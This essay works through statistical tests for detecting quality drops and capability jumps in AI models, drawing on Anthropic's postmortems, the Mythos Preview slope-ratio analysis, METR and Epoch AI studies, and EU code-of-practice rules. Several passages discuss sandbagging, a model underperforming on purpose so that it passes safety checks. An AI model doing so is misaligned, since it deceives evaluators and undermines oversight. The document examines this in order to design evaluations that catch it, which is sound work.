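Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. Detecting each one requires a different test. The company wrote that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that these missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. If misrouted requests were 20 percentage points less likely to succeed, the overall score would have fallen by 0.16 points at first and 3.2 points in the worst hour. If 10% of questions changed between right and wrong from one run to the next, a one-sided McNemar test would need about 240,000 questions to detect the first drop with 80% power, and about 600 to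 detect the second. The questions would also have to take the same route as customers' requests. Because later requests in a conversation usually went to the same server as the first, asking many questions in one conversation would provide little more information than asking one.

A much better test would send the same questions to each group of servers and compare their scores. The scores would then differ by the full 20 points, and about 50 questions would be enough to detect the difference even if 30% of the answers flipped.

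The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A count of such characters is far more sensitive to this fault than a capability score is. If one answer in 1,000 contains them and normally none do, a sample of 3,000 answers has a 95% chance of including at least one. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters.

The third fault sometimes removed the most probable next token from consideration. Whether it appeared depended on how many requests a chip was processing together and whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. A test for any change in first tokens would suit this fault well if it ran on every type of hardware under normal load. Anthropic said it would start running quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

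InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the complaints of early 2026 were caused by three product changes, each of which affected a different share of users on its own schedule. Nolan's *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (2026) covered the complaints nine days before Anthropic published its explanation.

One change to Claude Code, on March 4, lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium. According to devtake's *Anthropic admits three Claude Code bugs quietly tanked quality for six weeks*, customers who used the models directly were unaffected, so a monitor that queried the models directly would correctly have raised no alarm. Anthropic knew the date of this change, so before release it could have run an ordinary paired test for a drop in scores, using hard tasks in Claude Code.

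Another change was meant to clear Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Willison recounts that a bug cleared it again at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The bug passed human and automated code reviews, and Anthropic found it hard to reproduce because of two unrelated experiments, one of which hid it in most command-line sessions.

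A benchmark of uninterrupted tasks could not have shown this bug, however many tasks it had. The right test would run the same long tasks with and without an hour's pause, in the version of the product that customers use. It would also report the paused sessions separately, because if they made up 5% of all sessions, a ten-point fall in their success rate would lower the overall score by only half a point.

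## How is a capability jump told apart from expected progress?

A developer's new flagship model nearly always scores higher than its predecessor. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved 83% of the 1,507 tasks in CyberGym, a test of finding software weaknesses, while its predecessor Opus 4.6 solved 67%. Any test in the earlier sections would reject the hypothesis that nothing has changed, but customers and safety evaluators expected a gain and want to know whether it was larger than usual. The null hypothesis is therefore that the new score follows the existing trend, within the usual scatter.

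Measuring a long trend requires a scale without a ceiling. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, uses item response theory to combine many benchmarks into one number per model. Todd puts the number of benchmarks at 37 in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

A test of whether a jump exceeds expected progress has a sample of a handful of models instead of thousands of questions. This limits its statistical power, because an auditor can add more questions but can't add more past releases.

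### One new model against a fitted line

The simplest test fits a straight line to the scores of n past models and measures how far the new model lies above it. Let $t_i$ be the release date of model i, $\bar{t}$ the average date, and s the residual spread, which is the typical distance of the past scores from the line. If $\hat{y}$ is the score that the line predicts for the new model and y is its actual score, the test statistic is

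$$T = \frac{y-\hat{y}}{s\sqrt{1+\dfrac{1}{n}+\dfrac{(t_{\text{new}}-\bar{t})^2}{\sum_i (t_i-\bar{t})^2}}}$$

The 1 under the square root accounts for the new model's own scatter, 1/n for uncertainty in the line's height, and the last term for uncertainty in its slope, which matters more the further ahead the line is extrapolated. The tester compares T to Student's t-distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom.

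Take an invented developer with eight evenly spaced past models and a residual spread of 1.5 index points. For the ninth model, the square root is 1.27, and the one-sided 5% cutoff of the t-distribution with 6 degrees of freedom is 1.94. The new model must therefore lie

$$1.94 \times 1.5 \times 1.27 \approx 3.7$$

points above the line before the auditor can announce a jump. If falls below the line count too, the cutoff is 2.45 and the distance grows to about 4.7 points. An auditor who somehow knew the true line and the true spread would need only 2.5 points for a one-sided test.

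If the scatter is normal, independent and equally large throughout, this test is uniformly most powerful among unbiased tests, for much the same reason as the t-test for two rounds of essay marks. Its power is still poor. Suppose each release normally adds three points, and the ninth model adds six. The test detects this three-point excess only about 40% of the time. For 80% power, the excess must be about 5.4 points. Using twenty past models instead of eight would lower the distance above the line needed for significance from 3.7 points to 2.9. Adding more past models cannot lower it below 2.5, because the new model's own score also varies around the line.

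Real releases only partly meet the three conditions. Two models built on the same pretrained model share any good or bad luck in its training, so eight releases may provide only as much information as four or five independent ones. The newest model's score is also often the least certain, because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure it well. If that adds an independent error of two points, the distance in the example rises from 3.7 points to roughly 5.4. Analysts also often plot only the models that beat all earlier ones. This leaves out the disappointing releases, so the remaining points scatter less than the full set would, and a lucky model looks more unusual than it is.

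The result also depends on the scale, because changing the scale can bend a straight trend even though it doesn't change which of two models scores higher. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI models. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A developer whose models improved at a steady rate would seem to speed up as their time horizons passed through the 2-to-30-minute range.

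### A bend at an unknown date

A single model above the line may be a one-off. If progress itself has become faster, later models will keep pulling away from the old line. The usual way to write this down adds a bend at date τ:

$$y = a + b\,t + c\,\max(0,\,t-\tau) + \text{scatter}$$

The slope is b before τ and b + c afterwards, and the null hypothesis is c = 0.

If the auditor chooses τ before seeing the scores, for example as the day a developer began a new kind of training, an ordinary t-test of c is again UMP unbiased. If τ is the release date of the last old model, the extra term is zero for every model except the newest, and the test becomes the one in the previous section. A single new score isn't enough to distinguish a one-off jump from a steeper trend, so the auditor needs scores from later models too.

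Analysts usually don't specify the break date τ in advance, which causes a problem that the statistician Robert Davies analysed in 1977. Under the null hypothesis, c is zero and the extra term vanishes whatever τ is, so τ has no true value. Standard large-sample theory assumes that every estimate settles near its true value. That assumption fails for τ, and its estimate falls wherever the scatter looks most like a bend.

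An analyst who picks the break date from the data can correct for that choice by computing the t-statistic for every permitted date and comparing the largest with a cutoff calculated for the maximum. Suppose nine evenly spaced models follow a straight trend with scatter of known size. A one-sided 5% test at a single date chosen in advance rejects when the statistic exceeds 1.645. If the analyst instead tries all seven interior models as break dates and keeps the largest statistic, it will exceed 1.645 about 15% of the time. Trying only the last three gives about 9%. Keeping the false positive rate at 5% over all seven dates requires a cutoff of about 2.2.

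In 1993, Donald Andrews worked out cutoffs for long series when the date of the change is unknown. For a change in the average of a stable series, with a search over the middle 70% of dates, the two-sided 5% cutoff for the squared statistic is about 8.7, compared with 3.84 when the date is known. For a short series of models, simulation is easier. The auditor generates many sets of scores from a straight line with normal scatter and repeats the whole search on each. The cutoff is the value that the largest t-statistic exceeds in 5% of the sets. The true height, slope and spread don't affect the t-statistics, so this cutoff is correct even for nine models.

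An analyst who notices a bend in a chart and then tests only that date has also searched for a break by eye, so the ordinary cutoff fails in the same way.

No uniformly most powerful (UMP) test exists when the date is unknown, because each possible date has its own best test. In the example of nine models, suppose the trend bends at the fifth model and a test for a bend there would detect it 80% of the time. A test for a bend at the eighth would detect it only 41% of the time. The test that uses the largest statistic across all possible dates would detect it at least 61% of the time, which is a reasonable loss of power when the date is unknown. Andrews and Werner Ploberger later derived tests with the best average power over possible dates, but the auditor must decide how much weight to give each date.

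### Anthropic's slope ratio

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview introduced a measure of this kind. It uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of ECI, built from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic kept only the Claude models that advanced its frontier, fitted a two-piece linear trend to their scores, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It did this three times, placing the break at the release of each of the three models before Mythos Preview.

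The slope after the break was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the slope before it. With the break at Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, and with the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4.

So wide a range is what one unusually good model would produce with no change of pace at all. Imagine nine models that each add three points, except that the ninth lands six points above the line. The ratio then depends entirely on the break, if the later line starts at the model where the analyst puts it:

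| Break placed at | Later slope (points per release) | Ratio to the earlier slope |
|---|---|---|
| Model 8 | 9 | 3.0 |
| Model 7 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Model 6 | 4.8 | 1.6 |

All three ratios are above 1, but they come from the same high point, so they count as one piece of evidence. Anthropic was right to publish the whole range instead of only its most striking end. It also wrote that it didn't know whether the steeper slope would continue.

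We can more easily judge whether Mythos Preview was a real jump by its distance from the earlier trend line. Anthropic's later system card for Opus 4.7 reported that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above a line through the eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6. This excess would be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level if those eight models were evenly spaced and the residual spread around the line was below about 2.4 points. Anthropic describes the earlier trend as steady, so the jump was probably real on this index.

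To check its result, Anthropic recalculated the ratio after removing families of benchmarks and groups of models. It also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break when it first appears. The second check is sensible because testing every release at the 5% level will eventually produce a false break. Anthropic considered the ratio relatively stable, but concluded that the size of the bend varied significantly as it changed the data and methods.

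Anthropic's greatest concern was the choice of benchmarks. Most were too easy for Mythos Preview, and another reasonable selection could have made the model look better or worse. The error bars probably understate this uncertainty. Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, so any two subsets shared most of their members. For a simple average, scores from such subsets vary only half as much as scores from fresh sets of benchmarks would, so the bars should be about twice as wide if the benchmarks are treated as a sample from a larger pool.

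None of this can identify a cause. Anthropic cared about the cause because its safety policy is concerned with AI that speeds up AI research, and it gave four reasons for thinking that this hadn't produced the bend:

- The people behind the main advances said in interviews that they had made them without significant help from the AI models of the time.
- The slope up to Mythos Preview reflects work that earlier models could have helped with, so it is no measure of what Mythos Preview itself can contribute.
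- Technical staff put their own productivity gain from the model at about fourfold, but research also needs computing power for experiments. Anthropic estimated that overall progress had sped up less than twofold, and that reaching twofold would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.
- When the company followed up early reports of major discoveries by the model, the contributions turned out to be real but smaller than people had first thought, or of a different kind.

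The first reason is the most direct but also the hardest for an outsider to check, as Anthropic admitted, because the details are confidential. The second isn't really evidence against an AI-driven bend, because it only attributes the bend to earlier models. The third depends on a survey and on an estimate of how much labour alone can speed up research, so I would put little weight on the exact multiple.

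### More models, and more ways to draw the line

The next releases didn't continue the steeper slope. Opus 4.7, which followed within days, lay about one point above the old trend line, well within its usual scatter. Anthropic (2026) found in May that Opus 4.8 didn't advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. Neither model could affect the slope ratio, because the method counts only models that set a new best. After a one-off jump, the method therefore excludes evidence that would flatten the line until a model beats the new record. However, Opus and Mythos are separate model series, so a slower Opus trend wouldn't show that progress at the frontier had slowed.

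METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data, including scores of unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gave 1.4.

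The range of 1.1 to 2.9 is the better guide to the uncertainty. A confidence interval for a slope normally treats the index, the list of models and the break date as fixed, but those choices affect the estimate most. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. It also had stronger evidence than it could publish, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

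Unreleased models help distinguish a one-time jump from a lasting change in pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that the public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change in pace, but argues that the internal models rule this out. He also traces the estimate's rise from at least 1.5 in the Opus 5.5 system card to about 1.7 in a Haiku model's card and then to METR's 1.9. These figures share most of their data, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears.

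A third possibility is a jump followed by a modestly steeper trend. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a step at Mythos plus a slope 1.63 times the old one also matched the points well. dprkay also notes that two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, and suggests that each pair are different checkpoints of the same pretrained model. If so, not all the points on METR's chart are independent.

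The timing of a speedup also depends on which developer is measured. After METR's report, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that progress in OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024, and in Anthropic's about twofold in late 2025. An industry-wide frontier mixes these two histories, because most of its points come from whichever company is leading. Nostalgebraist asks why the later speedup shouldn't be the same one-time gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, reaching Anthropic a year late. A test for a bend in the trend would give the same result whether or not it was.

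METR guessed, with much uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and thought that other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. This is compatible with Anthropic's verdict in April, which concerned an earlier part of the trend.

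"On trend" isn't always the right null hypothesis. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) describes Anthropic's current threshold as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with the increase plausibly due to AI. A test for crossing that threshold should therefore compare the ratio of the current rate to that earlier rate with 2 rather than 1. An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for this ratio excludes 1 but includes values on both sides of 2, so it is evidence of a speed-up but doesn't settle whether progress crossed the threshold. Cotra thinks it had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

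### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) instead compared how well different curves forecast later scores. It fitted eight curves to each of four capability measures. The curves ranged from a single straight line, through lines with a break, to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, scored its predictions for the following six months, added one more observation, and repeated the process.

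Testing a curve on models left out of the fit guards against overfitting, which the slope ratio doesn't address. A flexible curve can always fit past data more closely than a straight line, but fitting noise doesn't improve its predictions for new models.

Data from 2023 onwards gave strong evidence of acceleration, rather than progress along a single straight line, on three of four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics tests. On these three, the best forecasts came from fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, a single straight line predicted best.

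Epoch AI says its method for ranking the curves isn't a formal test. It dropped one observation at a time, or a tenth of the data in a block, and kept any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. This shows how fragile the ranking is, but the false-alarm rate is still unknown. Seven of the eight curves allow progress to speed up, and one of them could win by chance even if the true trend were straight. A simulation like the one for the largest statistic could estimate how often that would happen.

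Splitting the models by type avoids a search over dates, because a model's type is known independently of its score. But analysts chose this split after seeing reasoning models do well, so it isn't quite the same as choosing a date in advance. Several other things also changed in those months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and of computing power when answering.

The three measures that agree are not independent evidence, because they cover many of the same models and all lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers have trained hardest. The exception, WeirdML, is not strong evidence of steady progress elsewhere. It has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a test for a bend in its trend would have little power.

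An earlier analysis by Epoch AI shows that such data can date a change only roughly. It put the break in ECI at April 2024, with growth 90% faster afterwards, and the break in time horizon at October 2024, with growth 40% faster. OpenAI's first reasoning model came out in September 2024, five months after the ECI break. A sudden jump in capability could explain the early date, because a fitted line that can change slope but not jump has to steepen early to meet the higher points.

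I still find the case for a speed-up in 2024 fairly convincing, mainly because it held up under four ways of choosing the data points. One used only the main numbered releases, and another prevented more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

### When loss and capability disagree

Researchers can test for jumps in pretraining loss as well as in capability indices. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code.

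In the METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight line segments to these figures. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

The sevenfold figure is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR later gave a range of four to ten times, depending on the fit. The ratio is unstable because its denominator, the earlier slope, is small. If that slope were 0.015 instead of 0.022, the ratio would be above ten with no change in the recent data. The difference between the slopes, 0.134 a year, is a more stable quantity to test. The test's cutoff would have to account for the break date being chosen from the same 13 points, only a few of which come after the break. METR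 left an unreleased OpenAI model out of the fit, so that model can serve as a limited check on whether the new line predicts scores it wasn't fitted to.

A straight line may also have been the wrong expectation. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, and that a model of about March 2026 then brought two years of research into use at once. If so, the bend is real but is largely catching up, and the slope should ease once the backlog is gone. The 13 points can't show whether this explanation is right. Data from a developer without such a delay would help, and Anthropic's loss curve, published in December, is a start. Techkoll reports that METR also sees a faster fall in that curve in 2026, though less clearly, and that the two companies' figures come from different texts and aren't directly comparable.

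A larger difficulty is that loss and capability don't always move together. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches models to solve problems and write code. According to Techkoll, he adds that large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains on ECI with almost no change in loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had capability scores of 127 and 149 but roughly the same loss, so a test on loss would have missed the jump.

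In 2026 the disagreement was reversed. Techkoll describes a METR note of December 5 that finds no break in ECI at the point where OpenAI's loss bends sharply. METR's own index, used alongside time horizons in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), has no break there either. The note suggests that models also differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem. That skill raises scores on both indices but isn't reflected in the pretrained model's loss. If either this skill or the one measured by the loss improved quickly while the other slowed down, the loss could bend while the indices stayed on trend. METR presents this explanation as a hypothesis.

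An auditor therefore has to state which quantity is expected to follow the trend before looking at any of the results. Testing both loss and an index means running each test at the 2.5% level to keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%. This reduces power, which is already low with a series of only eight or thirteen models.

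## How should an auditor divide the error budget between jumps and drops?

An auditor who accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm can allocate all of it to detecting jumps, allocate all of it to detecting drops, or divide it between the two. The choice depends on how harmful it would be to miss each kind of shift and how likely each kind is, so it can't be made on mathematical grounds alone.

### What each miss costs

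A missed jump can leave a newly dangerous ability without safeguards. In early 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic offered the model only to partners working on cyber defence instead of releasing it generally. If the company had mistaken it for a routine update and released it, attackers could have used it too.

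Any sensible test would have detected that leap, so the error budget matters more for smaller gains. These may also come without warning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) notes, as one limitation of its analysis, that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

A missed drop leaves customers paying for a damaged model, as happened with the faults in Claude Code. It can also mislead safety evaluators, because a score can fall when the test no longer draws out what the model can do. The scaffold may have broken, or the model may be underperforming on purpose (sandbagging). Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that some of its safety evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as prompting the model to reason step by step. An evaluator who takes a low score from a faulty test as evidence of safety could pass a dangerous model.

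The damage from a missed drop is also easier to undo than the damage from a missed jump. A developer can usually repair a degraded model in days or weeks, but can't undo an attack that has already happened. This is a good reason for a safety evaluator to assign more of the error budget to jumps. A hospital that relies on a model to summarise patients' notes has the opposite priority, since an unnoticed improvement does it no harm.

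### The main designs

The table compares five designs for the 400-question test, with a known baseline of 70%.

| Design | Budget for jumps | Budget for drops | Power against 76% | Power against 64% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided, for jumps | 5% | none | 85% | almost 0% |
| One-sided, for drops | none | 5% | almost 0% | 82% |
| Equal tails | 2.5% | 2.5% | 76% | 73% |
| Unequal tails | 4% | 1% | 82% | 61% |
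| Separate budgets | 5% | 5% | 85% | 82% |

The argument for a one-sided test is that an alarm is useful only if somebody acts on it. A developer that has compressed a model will release the compressed version if it is at least as good as the original, so only a drop would change the decision. Kübler and colleagues chose a one-sided test for this reason. An evaluator deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards may likewise act only on a jump. Allocating half the error budget to drops would reduce that evaluator's power by nine points and produce alarms that nobody will use.

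The usual objection to a one-sided test is that it can't detect an unexpected change in the other direction. If a compressed model scores six points higher than the original, something is probably wrong with the evaluation, and the developer should find out what before trusting any of the scores. People would notice an unexpected 20-point gain without a statistical test, but they can't tell a five-point gain from luck by eye, and once they have seen the score it is too late to choose another statistical test.

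Unequal tails address most of this objection with little loss of power. If the auditor reserves 1% for drops, the power to detect a jump falls from 85% to 82%, and the test detects a six-point drop 61% of the time. A pure one-sided test is therefore justified only if the auditor is confident that no drop would matter.

Equal tails, which split the error budget evenly between jumps and drops, suit an auditor with no reason to favour either direction. They are also easy to defend against accusations that the auditor chose the split to suit a client.

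Separate budgets work like the Jones–Tukey rule, with full power in each direction but an overall false-alarm rate of 10%. This is reasonable when different people respond to the two alarms. After a false jump, the safety team does some extra testing, and after a false drop, engineers search for a bug that doesn't exist, so neither team has much reason to give up power for the other. Each team can also choose its own questions, which helps because questions that the old model always fails are useful for detecting jumps but can't reveal a drop.

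### Weighting the two errors

Suppose the auditor has decided how much each kind of detection matters. The aim is to maximise

$$w_1 \times \text{power against } 0.76 \;+\; w_2 \times \text{power against } 0.64,$$

where the weights add up to 1 and the size stays at 5%. Let P₀(x), P₁(x) and P₂(x) be the probabilities of x right answers when the true score is 0.70, 0.76 and 0.64. The weighted average of the two powers is then

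$$\sum_{x\ \text{rejected}} \big[\,w_1P_1(x)+w_2P_2(x)\,\big].$$

The expression in brackets is itself a probability distribution. It describes a model that has jumped with probability w₁ and dropped with probability w₂. The auditor is therefore choosing between two fixed distributions again, and the Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the best test. It rejects when

$$w_1\frac{P_1(x)}{P_0(x)} + w_2\frac{P_2(x)}{P_0(x)} > k,$$

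with k chosen to make the size 5%.

The first ratio increases with each additional correct answer, and the second decreases. Their weighted sum is large for very high and very low scores and small in between, so the test rejects when the score is above an upper cutoff or below a lower one. The weighted sum equals k at both cutoffs.

With weights of 0.81 for the jump and 0.19 for the drop, the upper cutoff is 74.0% and the lower cutoff is 64.7%. A score at the upper cutoff is about 3.15 times as likely after the jump as with no change, and 0.81 × 3.15 is about 2.5. A score at the lower cutoff is about 13.3 times as likely after the drop as with no change, and 0.19 × 13.3 is also about 2.5. The error budget is split into 4% for the upper tail and 1% for the lower, as in the unequal design above.

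This test is slightly biased because it rejects about 4.3% of the time when the true score is 69.4%, compared with 5% when nothing has changed. The UMP unbiased test never rejects less often after a change than when nothing has changed, but it has lower weighted average power. An auditor who cares more about jumps has no reason to insist on an unbiased test.

**Where the weights come from.** A missed jump does harm only if there was a jump, so its weight should combine the probability of a jump with the cost of missing one:

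$$\frac{w_1}{w_2} = \frac{\text{probability of the jump} \times \text{cost of missing it}}{\text{probability of the drop} \times \text{cost of missing it}}$$

Suppose the auditor thinks that an update has a 3% chance of causing the jump and a 6% chance of causing the drop, and that missing the jump would do eight times as much harm as missing the drop. The ratio is (3 × 8) to (6 × 1), or 4 to 1, very close to the weights in the example.

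The formula counts only the part of a shift's harm that detection would prevent. If nobody would act on a detected drop, that part is zero for drops and the formula gives a one-sided test for jumps. So people who argue about one-sided tests are disagreeing about whether the preventable harm is ever exactly zero.

Even lopsided weights leave some of the error budget for the other direction. At 9 to 1 in favor of jumps, drops get 0.5%, and the auditor still detects a six-point drop about half the time. At 90 to 1, drops get only 0.03%, and the power is about 22%. The hospital might use weights of 1 to 5, which would put 1% on jumps and 4% on drops, with a power of 62% for jumps and 80% for drops.

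The weights don't need to be precise, because getting them somewhat wrong loses much less power than ignoring one direction entirely. With weights of 0.81 and 0.19, the best split has a weighted average power of about 78%, compared with 76% for equal tails and 69% for the one-sided test for jumps.

**Is 5% the right total?** Fixing the size is also a judgement about costs. If a false alarm has a cost too, the auditor can minimise the expected cost of all errors together. The test then rejects when

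$$\pi_1c_1\frac{P_1(x)}{P_0(x)} + \pi_2c_2\frac{P_2(x)}{P_0(x)} > \pi_0c_0,$$

where π₁, π₂ and π₀ are the probabilities of a jump, a drop and no change, c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two misses, and c₀ is the cost of a false alarm.

In the example, the chance of no change is 91%, and a size of 5% is about right if missing the jump is ten times as bad as a false alarm. If it is 100 times as bad, the best test rejects above 72.1% or below 66.9%. Its false-alarm rate is about 27%, and its powers are 97% and 88%. A ratio of 100 is reasonable for a dangerous ability, where an alarm might lead only to a week of further tests, so 5% may be too small a total for safety evaluators to divide.

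The auditor can estimate the probabilities of jumps and drops from the record of earlier updates, but should not leave the developer alone to decide how serious each kind of error is. False alarms delay the developer's releases, while the public bears much of the harm from a missed jump, so the developer will tend to give jumps too little weight. Before anyone sees the scores, a regulator or another representative of the people at risk should make this decision for a safety audit, and customers should make it for a quality audit.

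If the parties can't agree on a split, the auditor can publish two one-sided p-values, one for a jump and one for a drop. A reader who prefers the unequal design announces a jump if the jump p-value is at most 4%, or a drop if the drop p-value is at most 1%. Another reader can apply a different split, as long as they also chose it in advance.

### More questions ease the conflict

The two directions compete hardest when data are scarce. Here is the best split for the same weights of 0.81 and 0.19 as the number of questions grows:

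| Questions | Budget for jumps | Budget for drops | Power against 76% | Power against 64% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.5% | 0.5% | 57% | 24% |
| 400 | 4.0% | 1.0% | 82% | 61% |
| 800 | 3.4% | 1.6% | 98% | 93% |
| 1,600 | 2.8% | 2.2% | over 99% | over 99% |

With few questions, the test can't detect both shifts reliably, so the auditor does best to concentrate the error budget on the one that matters more. The test detects nearly every jump of this size anyway when there are 1,600 questions, so the auditor can give drops almost as much of the budget as jumps.

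A test for drops with a 1% error budget and about 630 questions has as much power as one with a 5% budget and 400 questions. If a client objects to unequal treatment of jumps and drops, the auditor can therefore often settle the argument by asking about 230 more questions. Detecting two-point shifts with the same power takes about nine times as many questions, which may be too expensive for agent tasks that take hours each.

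### Who has to prove what

Most of the tests so far treat the model as unchanged until the data show otherwise. When data are few, this favours the developer, because almost every model passes. The opposite default, as in an equivalence test, is to treat the model as changed until the data show otherwise. For jumps, the developer then has to reject the hypothesis that θ has risen by at least some margin.

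The table compares the two defaults, with a test size of 5% and a margin of three points. Each entry is the probability that the test finds no jump.

| Questions | Default: unchanged; true score 70% | Default: unchanged; true score 76% | Default: changed; true score 70% | Default: changed; true score 76% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 64% | 17% | 1% |
| 400 | 95% | 15% | 39% | 0.1% |
| 1,600 | 95% | under 0.1% | 85% | under 0.1% |

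With 100 questions, the first default has an almost two-in-three chance of clearing a model that has jumped by six points. The second has only about a one-in-six chance of clearing an unchanged model. Neither reliably shows whether a model has changed, but their errors benefit different people.

The choice of default also affects how much testing a developer will want to do. A developer that hopes to avoid extra scrutiny benefits from a short, noisy test under the first default and from a long, precise one under the second. This seems the strongest reason for a regulator to prefer the second default when the ability is dangerous. The drawback is that harmless updates must wait while the developer gathers evidence, and that delay is hard to justify for an ordinary quality check.

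Richter and colleagues, whose test uses the first default, suggest a generous tolerance for a company checking its own updates and a strict one, perhaps zero, for a regulator checking that a deployed model still matches the version it certified. A stricter tolerance makes alarms easier to raise, but the auditor still has to prove the change, so a regulator that tests with few questions will miss most small changes.

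Under the second default, a model passes more easily the lower it scores, so one that is sandbagging or running on a broken scaffold would pass very easily. An auditor can guard against this by combining both defaults. The developer has to rule out a rise of three points or more, and the auditor separately tests for a drop at the 1% level and investigates the evaluation if it finds one. With 1,600 questions, an unchanged model passes both checks about 84% of the time, and a model whose score has moved six points in either direction almost never does. The two checks can't catch a model that has become more able while a fault in the test hides the gain. Rerunning the old model in the same set-up is the best defence against this.

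### What current rules require

Developers of the most advanced models can follow a voluntary code to help show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code's safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects these developers to test their models. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the chairs of the drafting groups, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), give examples of triggers for a quick evaluation, including elapsed time, training compute, stage of development and who has access to the model, but none of the examples is a change in a score.

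The full text, online as Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists a material change in capabilities as one reason to update a model's risk report. This wording covers both rises and drops, although the examples (further training, new tools and more computing power for answering) would normally cause a rise. A drop that exposed a faulty test could also be a reason to update, under a separate clause about signs that the risk assessment was inaccurate.

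Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models every six months, unless a model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed. The code doesn't specify how to show that nothing has changed. A developer could run a small test, find no significant difference and treat this as proof, a mistake that equivalence tests are designed to prevent.

One provision does specify a direction. It lets a developer skip some requirements if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an approved reference model. Among other conditions, the new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must all be no higher than the reference model's, within a "negligible margin of error". The code gives no number for that margin, although its size greatly affects the chance of passing. With no margin, a model exactly as capable as the reference would have roughly an even chance of passing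 each benchmark, and about one chance in 1,000 of passing all ten if there were ten independent benchmarks.

The code also calls for a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement error, which suggests a default of "changed until shown otherwise". Under that default, each of the ten tests can use the full 5%, because a model that has risen by the margin or more on some benchmark can be cleared only if the test on that benchmark makes an error. But an equally able model has to pass all ten tests. With a margin of three points and known reference scores of 70%, an 80% chance of passing them all requires about 3,000 questions per benchmark. That is feasible for multiple-choice questions but not for long agent tasks.

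A low score therefore helps a developer qualify for lighter treatment, even though the same code requires developers to minimise under-elicitation and sandbagging. Those requirements are sensible, but they don't require developers to check the test when a score drops without explanation. The code's glossary mentions statistical significance and power as ways to show that an evaluation is sound, again without setting levels. Samwald and colleagues also require a safety margin in the final decision on whether a model's risks are acceptable. Each developer chooses and justifies the size of this margin, which must allow for later gains in capability and for the past accuracy of similar assessments.

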